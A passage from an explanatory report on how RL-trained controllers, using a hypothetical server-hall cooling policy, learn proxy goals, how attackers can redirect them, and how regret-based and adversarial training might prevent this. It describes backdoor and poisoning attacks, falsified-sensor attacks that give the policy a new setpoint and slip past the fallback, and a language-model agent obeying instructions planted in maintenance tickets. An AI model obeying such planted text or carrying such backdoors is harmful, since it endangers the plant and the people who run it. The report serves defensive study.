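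The scores also depended on the agents' history. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour. Features of the first target kept their appeal after the second stage of training, and if both targets shared a feature, its appeal grew while the new feature gained little. Brown and Young built a method called latent policy gradients to predict these patterns from the training sequence alone. It describes an object by a list of features $\phi$ and an agent by ten numbers $w$, compared with 4.8 million weights in the real network. The object's value to the agent is $\phi\cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ sets how readily agents learn each feature and how far they confuse it with others. Training on a target without a distractor, if it runs to convergence, raises the target's value to a fixed level $v^*$:

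$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + \frac{v^* - \phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

In a simplified case, let $v^* = 1$, start with $w = 0$, and assume that agents learn all features equally well and never confuse them. Training on a red diamond gives "red" and "diamond" a weight of 0.5 each. A red cross then already has a predicted value of 0.5, so a second stage of training on red crosses only needs to add the remaining 0.5. This raises "red" to 0.75 and "cross" to 0.25, whereas an agent trained only on red crosses would give "cross" a weight of 0.5. The weight on "diamond" stays at 0.5, although diamonds are no longer rewarded.

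The method used 57 fitted parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases, again excluding near-ties. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young compared only the two objects and ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither. The method's error was only about 1% larger on training sequences it had not been fitted to. A version that used only the last stage of training did much worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so the order explains little of the overall variation.

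The red-cross example suggests why tuning in the real hall might not remove a policy's reliance on the return-air reading. As long as the policy gets nearly full reward by using that reading, tuning has little to correct. Nobody has tested this in a plant. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers. A method that predicts the typical result of a training procedure might therefore still be wrong about the particular controller an engineer installs.

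### One agent, two proxies

Even a single trained agent may not have a single goal. The algorithm used in these mazes and in the CoinRun experiment trains an actor (the policy) and a critic, which predicts the return from the current state. Training uses the critic's predictions to evaluate the actor's moves. In CoinRun, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted much higher returns near the end and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. In a typical episode, the predicted return peaked just to the left of the end wall, where the coin had been in training.

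The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but the actor learned to go right and the critic learned to assign high value to being next to the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. It would have stopped at the wall if the actor had shared the critic's proxy.

Engineers who examined a critic to learn what goal their cooling policy was pursuing could therefore get the wrong answer. The risk is smaller in designs like Luo and colleagues', where the learned predictions themselves select the actions. The permeable wall is also a good model for plant tests because it separated two explanations that had always predicted the same behaviour.

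### Tests for the cooling policy

Engineers could make the changes below, preferably in a simulator first, to test whether the server hall's policy is tracking the return-air sensor or breaking down. The temperatures continue the invented example, in which the policy lets the return air reach 37°C.

| Change | Expected if the policy tracks return air | Expected if it has broken down |
|---|---|---|
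| The gap between the return air and the hottest rack narrows from 10 degrees to 4 | Return air settles at 37°C and the hottest rack at 33°C | Temperatures swing, drift or settle at no particular level |
| Repeat with different weather, loads and starting temperatures | Return air comes back to 37°C each time | The final temperature varies from run to run |
| Add 3 degrees to the return-air reading | The policy cools until the reading is 37°C again, so the true value is 34°C | The response has no consistent relation to the false reading |
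| Limit the fan speed | The policy asks for colder supply air and return air comes back to 37°C | The policy does not make up for the lost airflow |

A policy that really controlled rack temperature would ignore a false return-air reading but respond to a false rack reading, so engineers should test both. Adding 3 degrees to either reading is fairly safe, even in a working data hall, as long as a fallback is ready, because a competent policy would either do nothing or cool the racks further.

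Breakdown is easier to rule out than a simple rule, such as "raise the airflow by a fixed amount for every degree of return air above 36°C". Such a rule would pass some of the same tests as a policy that tracked 37°C. But under a heavy load or with limited fans, the rule would tend to leave the return air above 37°C, while the policy would use any remaining cooling to get back there. If the rule and the goal predict the same temperatures in every test, engineers can use whichever description is more convenient.

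### From mazes to thermostats

The maze results are a weak guide to small controllers. A maze agent takes in nearly 50,000 numbers at each step, so its complete rule is useless to a human reader. The cooling policy takes in a few dozen numbers and produces two, so it is much closer to the thermostat. Engineers could vary one reading at a time and plot the response. They could also train the policy in a readable form from the start. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained in a grid-world where the goal and the lava to be avoided never moved. Reading the tree was enough to see that the policy had learned that one layout and not the general task. If a cooling policy in this form relied on return air, engineers could see the branch that used it.

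The preference for shape over colour probably doesn't carry over, because it reflects how image-processing networks learn, and a list of temperatures has no shapes. The persistence of early goals is more likely to carry over, since it comes from training in stages, which engineers also do. The forced choice between two objects has no close equivalent in a hall where the policy continuously balances energy use against temperature. Luo and colleagues' controller, with 50 measurements and 12 outputs, is somewhere between the thermostat and the maze agent, and a full plot of its behaviour would be hard to read.

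Describing a controller by its goal is useful even for the simplest controllers. The rule of a PID temperature loop fits on one line, but it gives only the command that follows from a reading. To predict the final temperature from the rule, an engineer has to work through it together with the plant's response over many steps. Engineers still describe the loop as holding its setpoint because that description states the final temperature directly.

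## Whether an attacker can give a controller a new goal

An attacker can give a PID loop a new goal by changing its setpoint. The cooling policy has no setpoint for rack temperature. Any goal it has is implicit in its network's weights, so an attacker who wanted the racks at 33°C would have to falsify the policy's readings or interfere with its training. Researchers have done both in games, in simulations and on small robots. Most of their attacks only lowered a score or forced a particular action. A few gave a policy something close to a new goal, but those usually required a lot of access.

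### From a lower score to the attacker's reward

The early run-time attacks were plain disruption. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, altered the images that finished policies received while playing four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. In the basic version, they shifted every number in the input by a small amount $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that counted most against the policy's preferred action. A linear function shows how such shifts add up. If the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the worst shift changes it by

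$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

which grows with the number of inputs $d$. An Atari policy takes in four images of 84 by 84 pixels, so $d$ is 28,224. Shifting each pixel by a thousandth of the brightness range often cut the score by half or more. That is less than one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image, so the attacker would have to insert the change after the camera had digitised the scene.

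Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who could not see the victim's network. These attackers trained their own policies on the same game, found shifts that fooled those policies, and applied the same shifts to the victim's input. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim's training, but they still lowered the score considerably in most games. Keeping a controller's weights secret therefore gives only partial protection if the attacker has a copy of its simulator.

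In a plant controller with 40 readings of similar influence instead of 28,224 pixels, the same shift per input has about a seven-hundredth of the effect, so an attacker would probably have to move the cooling policy's readings by whole degrees. But people may find this harder to spot than a doctored picture, because a reading of 24°C looks no more suspicious than one of 26°C.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an attacker could steer a policy to a chosen state, which a lower score alone wouldn't show. Using a model that predicted future game images from a sequence of actions, the attacker searched for a sequence that would end in the chosen state. The attacker then altered the current image so that the victim would take the first action, and planned again from the new position. In three of five games, the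 victims reached the target state within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. The other two games contain several randomly moving enemies, which made the predictions less accurate.

These targets were an easy test. Lin and colleagues generated each one by playing random actions from the current position, rather than choosing states that were dangerous, and counted an attempt as a success if the final image was close enough to the target image. Reaching a state once also doesn't show that the controller has it as a goal. A controller that had adopted the attacker's goal would return to it after a disturbance, but this attacker had to work out every step.

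The same researchers found that an attacker doesn't have to alter every image. They altered the image only when the policy rated one action much higher than another, as it does in Pong when the ball is about to reach the paddle. On average, altering the image at a quarter of the steps lowered the score as much as altering it at every step.

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, came closest to installing a new goal at run time. Let $f$ be the victim's network, which scores each possible action, and let $x$ be the images it receives. The attackers put a second network, $g$, in front of it, so that the victim chose its actions from

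$$f\big(x + g(x)\big), \qquad \lVert g(x)\rVert_2 \le p$$

where $p$ limits the size of the alteration. They treated the two networks as one policy and trained it by ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward of their own, adjusting only the weights of $g$ and leaving $f$ as it was. The attackers did not have to plan individual deceptions, because $g$ learned whichever alterations made $f$ collect the new reward over time.

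Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight agents that played Pong well. A Pong player normally scores by getting the ball past the opponent. The attackers' reward instead gave a point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent was there to return it. Without interference, the agents collected about 100 of these points by accident over 40,000 frames. With $g$ in place, they scored far higher, doing as well as new agents trained from scratch on the attackers' reward. The limit on alterations works out at about 1.7% of the brightness range for a typical pixel, which is visible but would not bother a human player.

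A simpler attack used one network to choose the action the attacker wanted and a standard method to make the agent take it. This worked about as well as the learned network $g$ on the five agents the researchers had trained themselves, forcing the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time. On three agents from OpenAI, which had been trained for longer, it forced the chosen action only 49% to 61% of the time and collected much less of the attackers' reward. The network $g$ succeeded against both groups.

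Tretschk and colleagues set out five assumptions:

- While training $g$, the attacker can compute how the victim's outputs depend on its inputs, which requires access to its network.
- The attacker can alter the victim's observations.
- The attacker has enough computing power to train $g$.
- The attacker has the environment in which the victim learned.
- The victim stays the same, since any update would mean training $g$ again.

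Judged by behaviour, this was induced misalignment, because the attackers chose a goal in advance and the victims pursued it competently against an opponent that kept moving. But it isn't clear how much of that competence came from the victims. If $g$ could make $f$ take any action, the attackers would in effect have built a second controller and sent its commands through the first. They also trained $g$ by nearly the same procedure used to train the victims. An attacker who could do this for a plant would already have a simulator and the means to train a controller, so hijacking an existing policy might save little work. The experiment covered only one game and one alternative goal, so the paper's claim that attackers can impose an "arbitrary" reward goes beyond its evidence.

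### Altering commands instead of readings

An attacker can also change the commands on their way to the actuators, without altering the readings. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compares two such attacks with limited resources. One made the most damaging change it could at each step, within a limit for that step. The other planned several steps ahead within a limit on the total, so it could concentrate its changes when the agent was most vulnerable. With the same resources, the second attack did significantly more damage. Both required access to the policy's network, its training environment and its commands, and Lee and colleagues assumed that the victim had no active defences.

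Both attacks aimed for the lowest possible reward, so they are not evidence that altered commands can give a policy a new goal. Feedback would make that difficult. If an attacker slows the server hall's fans by a fifth, the air warms up, and a policy that still receives true readings commands more cooling until it has made up the difference or run out of capacity. To hold the racks at 33°C, the attacker would have to keep overriding the policy's commands. If the attacker falsifies the right reading instead, the same feedback helps the attacker, because the policy then corrects any departure from the temperature the attacker chose.

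### Poisoning the training records

Some controllers learn from a fixed set of plant records instead of a simulator. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied learners that use such records to estimate how the plant behaves and what earns reward, and then compute the best policy for those estimates. The attacker can read all the records, knows how the learner works, and changes only the recorded rewards. Write $r^0$ for the true rewards, $r$ for the altered ones and $\pi^\dagger$ for the policy the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then

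$$\min_{r}\; \lVert r - r^0 \rVert \quad \text{such that } \pi^\dagger \text{ is the learner's only best policy}$$

If the plant has a finite number of states and actions, and the records include every action in every state, the attack has a solution for any target policy. The paper's smallest example has two states, and the learner earns 1 for staying and 0 for moving. The attacker wants the learner to move every time, with a return 1 higher than for staying. At the example's discount factor of 0.9, the smallest change that achieves this is to swap the two rewards.

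Ma and colleagues also bound the cost of an attack. Let $\Delta$ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the attacker's choice of action falls short of the best alternative on the clean data, plus the required margin. If the attacker keeps the largest change to any single reward as small as possible, that change satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta \;\le\; \max_t |r_t - r^0_t| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta$$

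In the two-state example, $\Delta$ is 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 1.9, and the actual change is 1. The bounds don't depend on the number of records, so collecting more data would not necessarily make the individual changes larger or easier to notice. A target policy that is almost as good as the best one in every state needs only small changes.

The attacker has less freedom with a linear controller, which is closer to ordinary process control. Here the learner assumes that the cost is quadratic and computes a policy of the form $a = Ks + k$. An attacker can plant a particular $K$ and $k$ only if they would be optimal for some quadratic cost that the learner allows. Any policy the attacker plants is therefore the best policy for some goal of that form. For a single temperature $s$, ignoring the cost of control effort, the quadratic cost

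$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - 27s + c$$

differs only by a constant from $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-27)^2$, so the controller aims for 27°C. If altered rewards lead the learner to estimate 33 instead of 27, it will compute a controller that aims for 33°C just as skilfully.

King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, planted policies in the same type of controller by falsifying the sensor data in its records. This is a harder optimisation problem, but their algorithm solved it in several case studies. In a plant, false sensor data could be harder to detect than altered rewards. The server hall's reward is a formula, so an engineer could discover altered rewards by recalculating them from the recorded energy use and rack temperatures. This check would not reveal false rack temperatures.

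### Backdoors that arrive with a supplier's product

A poisoned policy misbehaves from the start, whereas a backdoored one behaves normally until a trigger appears. Most older backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning require an attacker who can read and rewrite the victim's training data. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone with that much access would hardly need a backdoor. The paper's own attack, SCAB, uses a ready-made agent that the victim's owner downloads as a training opponent. This agent makes only legal moves. It occasionally signals by standing still for four steps, and if the victim responds with the moves the attacker wants, the agent plays to lose for a while.

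In three games, with a 3% probability of starting a trigger during training, the signal later produced the chosen moves between 31% and 91% of the time. The worst case was the game Surround, where the victim lost 92% of its score when triggers took up 30% of the steps. In one version of Pong, the backdoor also lowered the victim's score from 18.9 to 15.3 when nobody used the trigger.

Liu and colleagues found that victims with a memory were consistently more vulnerable than those that saw only the last ten frames. But Schott and colleagues list memory among the features that make a policy more robust at run time, because one false observation then has less influence on its actions. Designers therefore face a trade-off when deciding whether to give a controller memory.

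SCAB plants a fixed sequence of moves. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, planted something closer to a different goal. They attacked safe reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \kappa$$

The attacker trains the policy and then supplies it to the user. The policy imitates a safe policy unless a trigger is present, in which case it imitates one that seeks reward regardless of the safety cost. In the simulated tasks, an agent had to reach a destination without entering hazardous areas, and the trigger was a particular arrangement of five vases. In one version of the car task, the trigger raised the average safety cost from 23 to 48, against a limit of 25, and the average reward from 16 to 22. The attack met the researchers' criteria in 40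 of the 45 combinations of task and settings they tabulated. However, these criteria compare averages, and costs varied so much between episodes that some episodes without the trigger must also have exceeded the limit.

In the server hall, this kind of backdoor would in effect delete the penalty for hot racks from the reward. The policy would still save energy, probably more than before, so a manager watching the electricity bill would see an improvement.

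*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Daze, an attack hidden in the simulator. Many simulators only receive actions and return states, and users calculate the rewards separately, so the attacker can neither see nor change them. Daze instead exploits the fact that random actions do badly in almost every task. The simulator rarely displays the trigger, but when it does, and the policy doesn't take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaces the policy's next few actions with random ones. This lowers the policy's reward, so it learns to take the attacker's action when the trigger appears.

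Rathbun and colleagues prove that if random behaviour is never optimal, any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears and is also optimal in the honest simulator. A performance test without the trigger would therefore show nothing wrong. Real training only approximates an optimal policy, but Daze succeeded 92% to 99.9% of the time in simulation, with the trigger appearing on at most 1% of steps in the standard benchmarks. The researchers then moved the policies to two real robots. When the trigger was present, one drove into another robot at a crossing and the other dropped the ball it was carrying. These demonstrations did not measure a success rate on the hardware.

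In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often their attack, DGBA, succeeded on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances). The trigger is a printed patch on the floor, which changes the camera image but not the LiDAR readings. The robot did what the attacker chose, such as turning or driving straight towards an obstacle, in 83.5% of trials, while three older attacks succeeded in 21% to 57%. Without the patch, the robot reached its destination 89.1% of the time, almost as often as with a policy that had no backdoor.

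The researchers attribute the older attacks' poor results largely to the LiDAR, whose readings varied, so the policy never received quite the same input twice, even with the same patch in view. Their own attack's success rate fell to 43.4% when they used a single patch design instead of many. This fits their explanation, although changes in lighting and viewing angle could also account for some of the difference. They describe an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training images, but their procedure also trains the policy directly to behave as the attacker wants, which requires control of the training run.

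| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Result | Known defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAB | Supplies an agent that takes part in the victim's training | Trigger worked 31% to 91% of the time in three games | Further training with normal agents cut one success rate only from 83% to 70% |
| PNAct | Trains the policy | Safety cost exceeded its limit with the trigger in most settings, usually with no loss of reward | None tested; its designers argue that existing defences don't apply |
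| Daze | Supplies the simulator, but cannot see or change rewards | 92% to 99.9% in simulation, plus demonstrations on two robots | None directly applicable; its designers recommend simulators whose code users can inspect |
| DGBA | Alters training images and, in practice, the training procedure | 83.5% on a real robot, or 76.3% with another training algorithm | None tested |

All of these attacks except PNAct make a policy perform fixed actions or movements. In a plant, this behaviour would be fairly easy to contain if limits enforced outside the policy ruled out the action. A policy that pursued a different goal within those limits would be harder to recognise.

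### Instructions planted in text

An attacker can give a language-model agent a new goal by writing it in text the agent reads. Suppose an agent reads the server hall's maintenance tickets and can change the cooling policy's settings. If someone adds a sentence to a ticket telling the reader to raise the temperature limit, the agent may obey it as an instruction instead of treating it as part of the record. The attacker does not need to know the network's weights or have a simulator.

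*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers on risks to robots, vehicles and other AI systems that act in the physical world. It describes how agents can misuse their tools, for example by sending unsafe commands to actuators, and how attackers can corrupt an agent's stored memory so that it repeats unsafe behaviour. The survey is mostly about robots and vehicles, so it is weak evidence about control rooms. The cooling policy itself is not open to this attack, because it reads only numbers, but an agent with permission to change the policy's limits or retrain it could pass on the attacker's goal.

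### A proxy goal gives the attacker a setpoint

Most of these attacks do not depend on whether the victim has learned the goal its designers intended, but a policy that has learned a proxy can be much easier to redirect. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this, although they were not studying security, when they misdirected their sphere-visiting agent by replacing its partner with an anti-expert. They didn't have to calculate perturbations or change the agent's weights, because anyone who controlled the partner could steer the agent.

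The return-air sensor plays the same role for the cooling policy. The policy lets the return-air reading settle at 37°C. If an attacker adds $b$ degrees to the reading, the true temperature of the return air settles at $37-b$. With the usual gap of 10 degrees, and ignoring limits outside the policy for now, the hottest rack settles at

$$T^{\text{hot}} = (37 - b) - 10 = 27 - b$$

With $b=-6$, the hottest rack reaches 33°C. This gives the attacker the setpoint that the policy seemed to lack, and the policy itself keeps the rack near 33°C as the weather and load change. Only two of the five assumptions made by Tretschk and colleagues still apply: that the attacker can alter the observations and that the policy stays the same. The attacker must also know which sensor the policy follows, but could find out as the engineers did, by slightly changing a reading and watching the response.

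A policy that had learned the intended goal would be harder to redirect. It would respond to the hottest rack, so the attacker would have to falsify the reading of every rack that was going to exceed the limit. In a hall with 40 racks, that could mean falsifying 40 sensors instead of one.

The one-sensor attack is also easier to stop, because the rack readings remain true. The plant would still switch to its fallback controller when a rack passed 29°C, whereas false rack readings could both mislead the policy and disable this safeguard. To avoid the switch, the attacker would have to keep the racks less than two degrees over their limit. The 25°C cap on supply air would also help keep the racks cool, except where hot exhaust leaks into a rack's intake, which is more likely when the fans run slowly.

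A proxy could also make poisoning easier, because an attacker would not have to delete every training week in which the rack and return-air temperatures diverge. By the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the wrong policy can pass training once the share of such weeks is below the training tolerance. None of the attack studies described here compared policies that had learned a proxy with policies that had not, so how much easier a proxy makes an attack has not been measured.

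### What a plant makes harder and easier

Several of these attacks need far more practice than a real plant can provide. Tretschk and colleagues trained $g$ for more than 40 million frames, which is over 10 million decisions at one decision every four frames. At the roughly 300 samples a day that Luo and colleagues obtained, collecting that many from one plant would take about 90 years, so the attacker would need a good simulator.

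Sensors that the attacker can't reach are another obstacle, as the results with a single patch suggest. Plant controllers typically read temperatures, flows and power use, and an attacker may be able to falsify only some of these. But extra sensors make a policy harder to mislead only if it uses them, and the cooling policy that follows the return air doesn't use its rack readings.

Slow dynamics can help both operators and attackers. The 40 steps in which Lin and colleagues lured their agents to a target would take more than three hours in the server hall, so operators would have time to notice and respond. However, the attacker would have five minutes to calculate each alteration, and a constant error in the return-air reading would require no further calculation.

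Plants also tend to keep a working controller for a long time. Freezing its weights prevents drift, but an attacker who has learned how the frozen controller responds can rely on that knowledge until someone retrains it.

An attacker could plausibly gain the access that backdoor attacks require in industry, because few plant owners are likely to build both the simulator and the policy themselves. ENEOS and Aramco, for example, both use controllers supplied by Yokogawa. Nothing suggests that those controllers contain backdoors, but someone who compromised a supplier could gain the access that Daze or PNAct assumes without entering a customer's network. Customers could test a finished policy in a simulator from another source, but they would discover the backdoor only if their tests happened to include its trigger.

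## Whether training can prevent the wrong goal

An attacker can redirect the cooling policy by falsifying a single sensor, because the policy relies on the return-air temperature and ignores the rack readings. The policy learned to do this in training, so different training might prevent it. Researchers have tested two kinds. Regret-based training favours conditions in which pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward, while adversarial training exposes the policy to false readings and altered commands. A plant may need both, because even a policy with the right goal depends on accurate temperature readings.

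### Why random variety is not enough

Domain randomisation is the standard way to prepare a policy for varied conditions. The simulator draws the weather, server load and state of the equipment at random from a fixed distribution, and training maximises the average return over the draws. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, acknowledge its successes but point out that it works only if random draws produce useful examples. They describe mazes with a key and a locked door in random places, where the agent can usually walk round the door and ignore the key. In a very small share of the mazes, the door blocks the only route, and these mazes are potentially the hardest to learn.

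More randomness can even make it rarer for training to include the weeks that expose the policy that tracks return air, which are those with only a few busy racks. Suppose a simulator independently makes each of 40 racks busy or idle with equal probability. Nearly every simulated week then has around 20 busy racks, and the chance of four or fewer is about 1 in 11 million. Theorem 1 implies that a policy that fails only in weeks with so few busy racks can still pass training.

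If the engineers already suspect the return-air sensor, they can have the simulator concentrate the load in a fifth of all weeks. In the published grid-world and game experiments, ordinary training needed roughly 10% at most. A proxy that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with.

### Minimising the worst regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training objective that does not require anyone to know the proxy. It uses regret, the amount by which policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return in level $\theta$:

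$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

For a mix of levels $\Lambda$, the regret $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average over that mix. Training then looks for the policy with the lowest regret when an adversary picks the mix that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

This objective is called minimax expected regret. The adversary is part of the training program, not an attacker.

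Their Theorem 2 says that if training ends with a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, then for any mix of levels $\Lambda$ that it meets in use,

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda) - \varepsilon$$

The proof is short if the policy can observe which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the mix in real use.

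The bound does not depend on $\alpha$ or $\beta$, the shares of distinguishing levels in training and in use, so it doesn't matter how rare those levels were at first, provided the adversary can select them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also cover two less ideal cases. If the adversary finds a mix that is only close to the worst, the bound loosens in proportion to the adversary's shortfall. If the policy sees only part of its situation, as a plant controller does, the bound must allow for the regret that no fixed policy could avoid.

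In the server hall, such an adversary would choose weeks with uneven load. The policy that tracks return air loses at least 0.8 in those weeks, so it would fail.

Training on the conditions with the lowest return can fail when some conditions are hard for every policy. Suppose the best possible return in an extreme heatwave is 0.1. The policy that tracks return air achieves this, and it gets 0.2 in a week with uneven load, where the best possible is 1. An adversary that selects for low return would keep choosing the heatwave, where the policy cannot improve. An adversary that selects for high regret would choose the uneven week, because the policy's regret is 0.8 there and zero in the heatwave.

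### How rare conditions enter training

In practice, the adversary is often a program that draws new levels at random, runs the current policy in them, estimates the regret and stores the levels where regret is highest. The policy trains only on the stored levels, and the program updates their regret estimates as the policy learns.

Suppose the program simulates 10,000 weeks for the server hall and keeps the worst 100. At $\alpha = 0.005$, about 50 of the 10,000 have uneven load. The policy has a regret of 0.8 in those weeks and close to zero in the rest, so all 50 are kept and make up half the store. This raises the policy's average loss in training from 0.004 to 0.4, which is far more than enough to change the policy. Once the policy begins to act on the rack readings, its regret in those weeks falls and other weeks replace them in the store. The program can find this weakness without any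 prior information about the return-air sensor.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two programs of this kind, robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥), described above, and ACCEL. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels to produce more levels like the ones that caused trouble. They compared both with domain randomisation in their three grid-worlds, where the proxies were a corner, a dish and keys. In the key world, training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and the final tests used only distinguishing levels.

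Below the thresholds of about 10%, or 1% in the dish world, agents trained by domain randomisation did well in familiar levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in unfamiliar ones, so they had kept their skills. In the corner world, every regret-based method learned the intended goal at 1%, and some needed less. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, and it then generalised well in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

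The case where the original distribution contains no distinguishing levels is different, because PLR⊥ can only replay levels that have already come up. In the main experiments, ACCEL could not create distinguishing levels by editing ordinary ones either. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the original distribution still contained no distinguishing levels.

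### When the regret estimate is wrong

A graph algorithm calculated the exact best return for each maze, but most real tasks can't be solved this way. The more practical version estimated the best possible return as the highest the agent had ever achieved in that level. In the key world, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

The likely reason is that an agent seldom earns a high return by chance in a level with only three chests. The highest recorded return is then too low, so the agent's regret appears small and the adversary passes over the levels that would correct the agent. ACCEL's ability to edit levels seems to have led it further in the wrong direction.

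Better estimates exist, but each has drawbacks. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a method that trains a separate optimal policy for every condition it evaluates, which takes a lot of computation when training is slow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that a poor estimate can favour tasks in which the agent fails through bad luck. For a plant controller, such tasks might be simulated weeks in which a chiller breaks down at random.

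*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) does not use regret and instead favours levels that the agent sometimes solves. A common score for this is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, which is highest when the agent succeeds 50% of the time. This looks risky as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that reliably pursues a proxy may always fail a level that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. That level would then score zero, just like one the agent has mastered. Mead and colleagues' regret estimate finds hard levels better than older estimates do, but they also set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, to exclude impossible levels. Neither paper tested for goal misgeneralisation, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

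Mead and colleagues also found that methods replaying random levels fail as environments grow, because random draws rarely contain the hard cases. This is discouraging for industrial plants, which have far more variables than a small maze. Mead and colleagues instead train a second network to build the level while the agent explores it.

### Asking a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model to look for conditions missing from training in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner, then paused training and gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and 300 of the mouse's runs. In 80% of queries, the model identified that training could not distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching its usual location.

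The researchers assumed that the true reward would be unavailable in new mazes. They therefore moved the cheese around, recorded 158 more runs, and had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. A reward model fitted to these choices then guided the rest of the training, which took place in the original mazes. The researchers also varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear in training, and for seven of the sizes the mouse found relocated cheese more often. It did not improve when the cheese had only one possible position, because it had no reason to act differently in the original mazes, however the reward model scored its runs.

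In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to search for levels that reveal a wrong goal. Brown and Young aimed in 2026 to predict which goals a training sequence will produce, rather than to prevent the wrong ones. The diagnosis is probably the most useful part of the 2024 method for a plant. Engineers could ask a language model which quantities always move together in their simulator, then make those quantities vary independently and train the controller on the result. They would not need the model to judge the runs, because they can calculate the server hall's reward in any simulated week.

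### Training against false readings and commands

Regret-based training varies the true conditions in the plant. Falsified readings are a separate problem because, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) explains, they change what the controller receives but not the true state. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm or a second network alters the controller's readings or commands within set limits, and the controller learns to earn reward despite these changes.

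Random sensor noise is a weak substitute for a deliberate attack. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that an ordinarily trained controller of a simulated running robot scored an average of 10,985 with accurate readings, 6,411 with random errors, and −51 under the strongest attack.

The most relevant industrial example is a simulated wind farm. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to turn two turbines slightly away from the wind, so that the front turbine's wake would miss the one behind. An adversary could falsify the turbines' readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. The researchers trained controllers and adversaries in turn, each new controller against the latest adversary. Under the worst attack in the final comparison,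 the best controller still produced 7.9% more power than turbines that faced the wind. A controller trained with random sensor errors lost 39%, and one attack made it request angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine.

The 7.9% figure is not a guarantee. In this training method, the adversaries consistently beat the controllers they had trained against, so a new adversary might well have beaten the winning controller too. Quick and colleagues stress that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results, and they left turbulence out of the simulation.

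The researchers also tested a conventional controller that calculated the turbine angles from a physical model. False readings could wipe out its gains but could not reduce power below the ordinary level, because the researchers assumed that the turbines would apply its corrections relative to the true wind direction, much as safety limits on real turbines prevent extreme angles. Such a limit works without adversarial training, provided the attacker can't falsify the measurement it relies on.

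*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) reports that similar training kept voltages stable under attack in simulated electricity networks with many small generators.

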